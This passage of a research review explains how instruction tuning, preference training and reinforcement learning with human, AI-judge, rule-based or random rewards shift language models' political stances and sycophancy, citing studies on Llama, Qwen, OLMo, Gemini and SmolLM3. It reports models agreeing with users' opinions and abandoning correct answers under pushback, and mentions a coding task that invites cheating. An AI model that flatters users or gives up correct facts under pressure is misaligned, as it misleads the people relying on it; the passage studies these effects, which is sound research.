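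Instruction tuning changed these stances the most, and did so quickly. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

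Preference training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's human comparisons usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which seems too strong, since PPO raised supportive responses on climate change by 20 points in one set of runs. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses mostly take the same side and differ in style. The reward gap between the two sides is then close to zero, so under the formula for the ideal trained policy, training should barely change the ratio of their probabilities.

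To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now shifted stances strongly when the preferred side was already common in the model's responses, but only partly when it was rare. PPO barely changed the smaller Llama model's stance on immigration whichever side the labels favored, apparently because of its penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stances moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty. The same preferences can therefore change a model's stances a lot or hardly at all, depending on the training algorithm and its settings.

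Much larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only instruction tuning after pretraining. On moral dilemmas, harmful requests and a coding task that invites cheating, these versions behaved much like the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers hadn't expected this and don't extend the finding to other model families.

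Rewards may still matter despite these results, because the examples in instruction tuning often come from models that earlier rewards had shaped. The WildChat responses came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The Llama model learned GPT-3.5's neutral tone by imitating those responses, without any rater scoring Llama's answers. Such traits can be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly.

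Sycophancy also appears before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at each training stage. By the end of instruction tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

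OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points in preference training, then by 11.7 points, the largest late increase, in the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was unexpected because an answer checker doesn't reward agreement with someone's politics. The increase could be a side effect of learning to follow instructions closely, or it could come from chat data scored by an AI judge, if that stage included any.

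By contrast, the same model's tendency to give in on facts rose during preference training, as described earlier. Blank and colleagues also came close to the ideal comparison by training the same instruction-tuned checkpoint separately on each half of the preference data. The model gave in less after training on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged than after training on the pairs from the two Qwen models. So the source of the preferences affected sycophancy even with the starting model fixed, though neither source was human.

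### Rewards that are wrong or random

If a model improves even when its rewards are random, the improvement must come from something other than the grader's preferences. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with increasingly useless rewards and measured its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
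|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same useless rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Even Qwen gained little from them on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended.

Part of the explanation is Qwen's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, Qwen used code in 65% of its responses and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with useless rewards, it used code in about 90% of its responses or more. If nothing else had changed, a rise from 65% to 90% would have raised accuracy only from about 49% to 58%. Either Qwen also became more accurate both with and without code, or it switched to code mostly on problems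 where code helped.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of this habit to the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average, but because the limit restricts rare tokens more, training can still make already common tokens more likely.

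Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations and leaves the question open. One is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. The other is that the algorithm's bias is too small to matter and that strong models improve for some other reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the test's prompt format probably understated Qwen's ability before training. Memorizing the test seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since random rewards also raised one OLMo 2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). The training prompts in that experiment were meaningless strings with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

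AI judges can also be quite inaccurate and still train a useful model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with judges of varying quality, then had three frontier models grade the results. Models trained with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average within one point of those trained with the best available judge, and its grading cost about 1% as much as the frontier models'. A judge's agreement with the frontier models didn't reliably predict how well the model trained with it would do.

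However, the smallest student, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell well below its starting score under a weak judge, LFM2 24B. Students also fell below their starting scores when Qwen3 8B was the judge, although that judge agreed fairly well with the frontier models. Plesner and colleagues trained only Qwen3 models, so other model families may be less tolerant of imperfect judges. The frontier models also graded with rubrics, which have the blind spots described earlier.

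These results concern capability more directly than values. A mathematics problem has a right answer whatever the grader prefers, and a model that can already find it may improve from almost any training that makes it use its best method more often. There is no equivalent right answer about how much to weigh kindness against candor. For values, a random reward might strengthen whichever disposition was already common, good or bad, but these studies measured only task performance. They do show why the ideal experiment needs a copy of the model trained with random rewards. Without one, researchers could credit human raters with a change that random rewards would also have produced.

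### How real pipelines combine the sources

DeepSeek began R1 by training a pretrained model to imitate a few thousand worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based checks. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered out those with wrong answers or mixed languages, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then trained the original pretrained model on the new examples. Finally, it ran a last round of reinforcement learning, adding preference-based rewards near the end.

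Restarting from the pretrained model discarded every change that the first round of rewards had made to the network, so that round could affect the new model only through the filtered examples. If training on the checks had given the model an attitude toward graders that never affected its written solutions, the restart would probably have removed most of it, though subliminal learning might have preserved a little.

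The developers of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 trained their models on AI preferences first, then with programmatic checks. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The developers trained the model on those preferences, then rewarded it for correct mathematics answers and for complying with precise constraints. They repeated this last step twice for the 13-billion-parameter model because its mathematics scores were lower than an earlier version's.

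The formula for the ideal policy shows how one stage can hide another. If each stage penalizes drift from the model that the previous stage produced, the effects on the log-odds between two responses add up:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + β₁ · gap₁ + β₂ · gap₂ + β₃ · gap₃,

where each gap is the difference in reward that the stage's grader gives the two responses. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time. Human ratings add 2 to the log-odds of agreeing, an AI judge then subtracts 3, and a test suite adds nothing. The rate goes from 50% to 88%, then to 27%. Someone who compared only the first and last models would conclude that reward training had cured sycophancy, and would never see that the human ratings had made it much worse.

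In practice, unlike in this idealized sum, the order of the stages matters, because a grader can't reinforce a response that an earlier stage has nearly eliminated, and because each stage directly affects only the kinds of prompt it includes. A habit from chat training can therefore survive a long stage of training on mathematics. Huang and Cai's maps are consistent with this. In both released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, the map after preference training scored above 0.9 as a predictor of the final one, so the last stage barely changed where the model yields. The larger OLMo 2 32B was an exception, and acquired most of its final map during the stage with verifiable rewards.

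Yang and colleagues tested how often SmolLM3, a small open model, abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The rate was 65.9% after pretraining. An intermediate stage brought it down to 24.5%, instruction tuning raised it to 53.4%, and it was 42.6% in the released model. Comparing only the pretrained and released models would miss the increase from instruction tuning.
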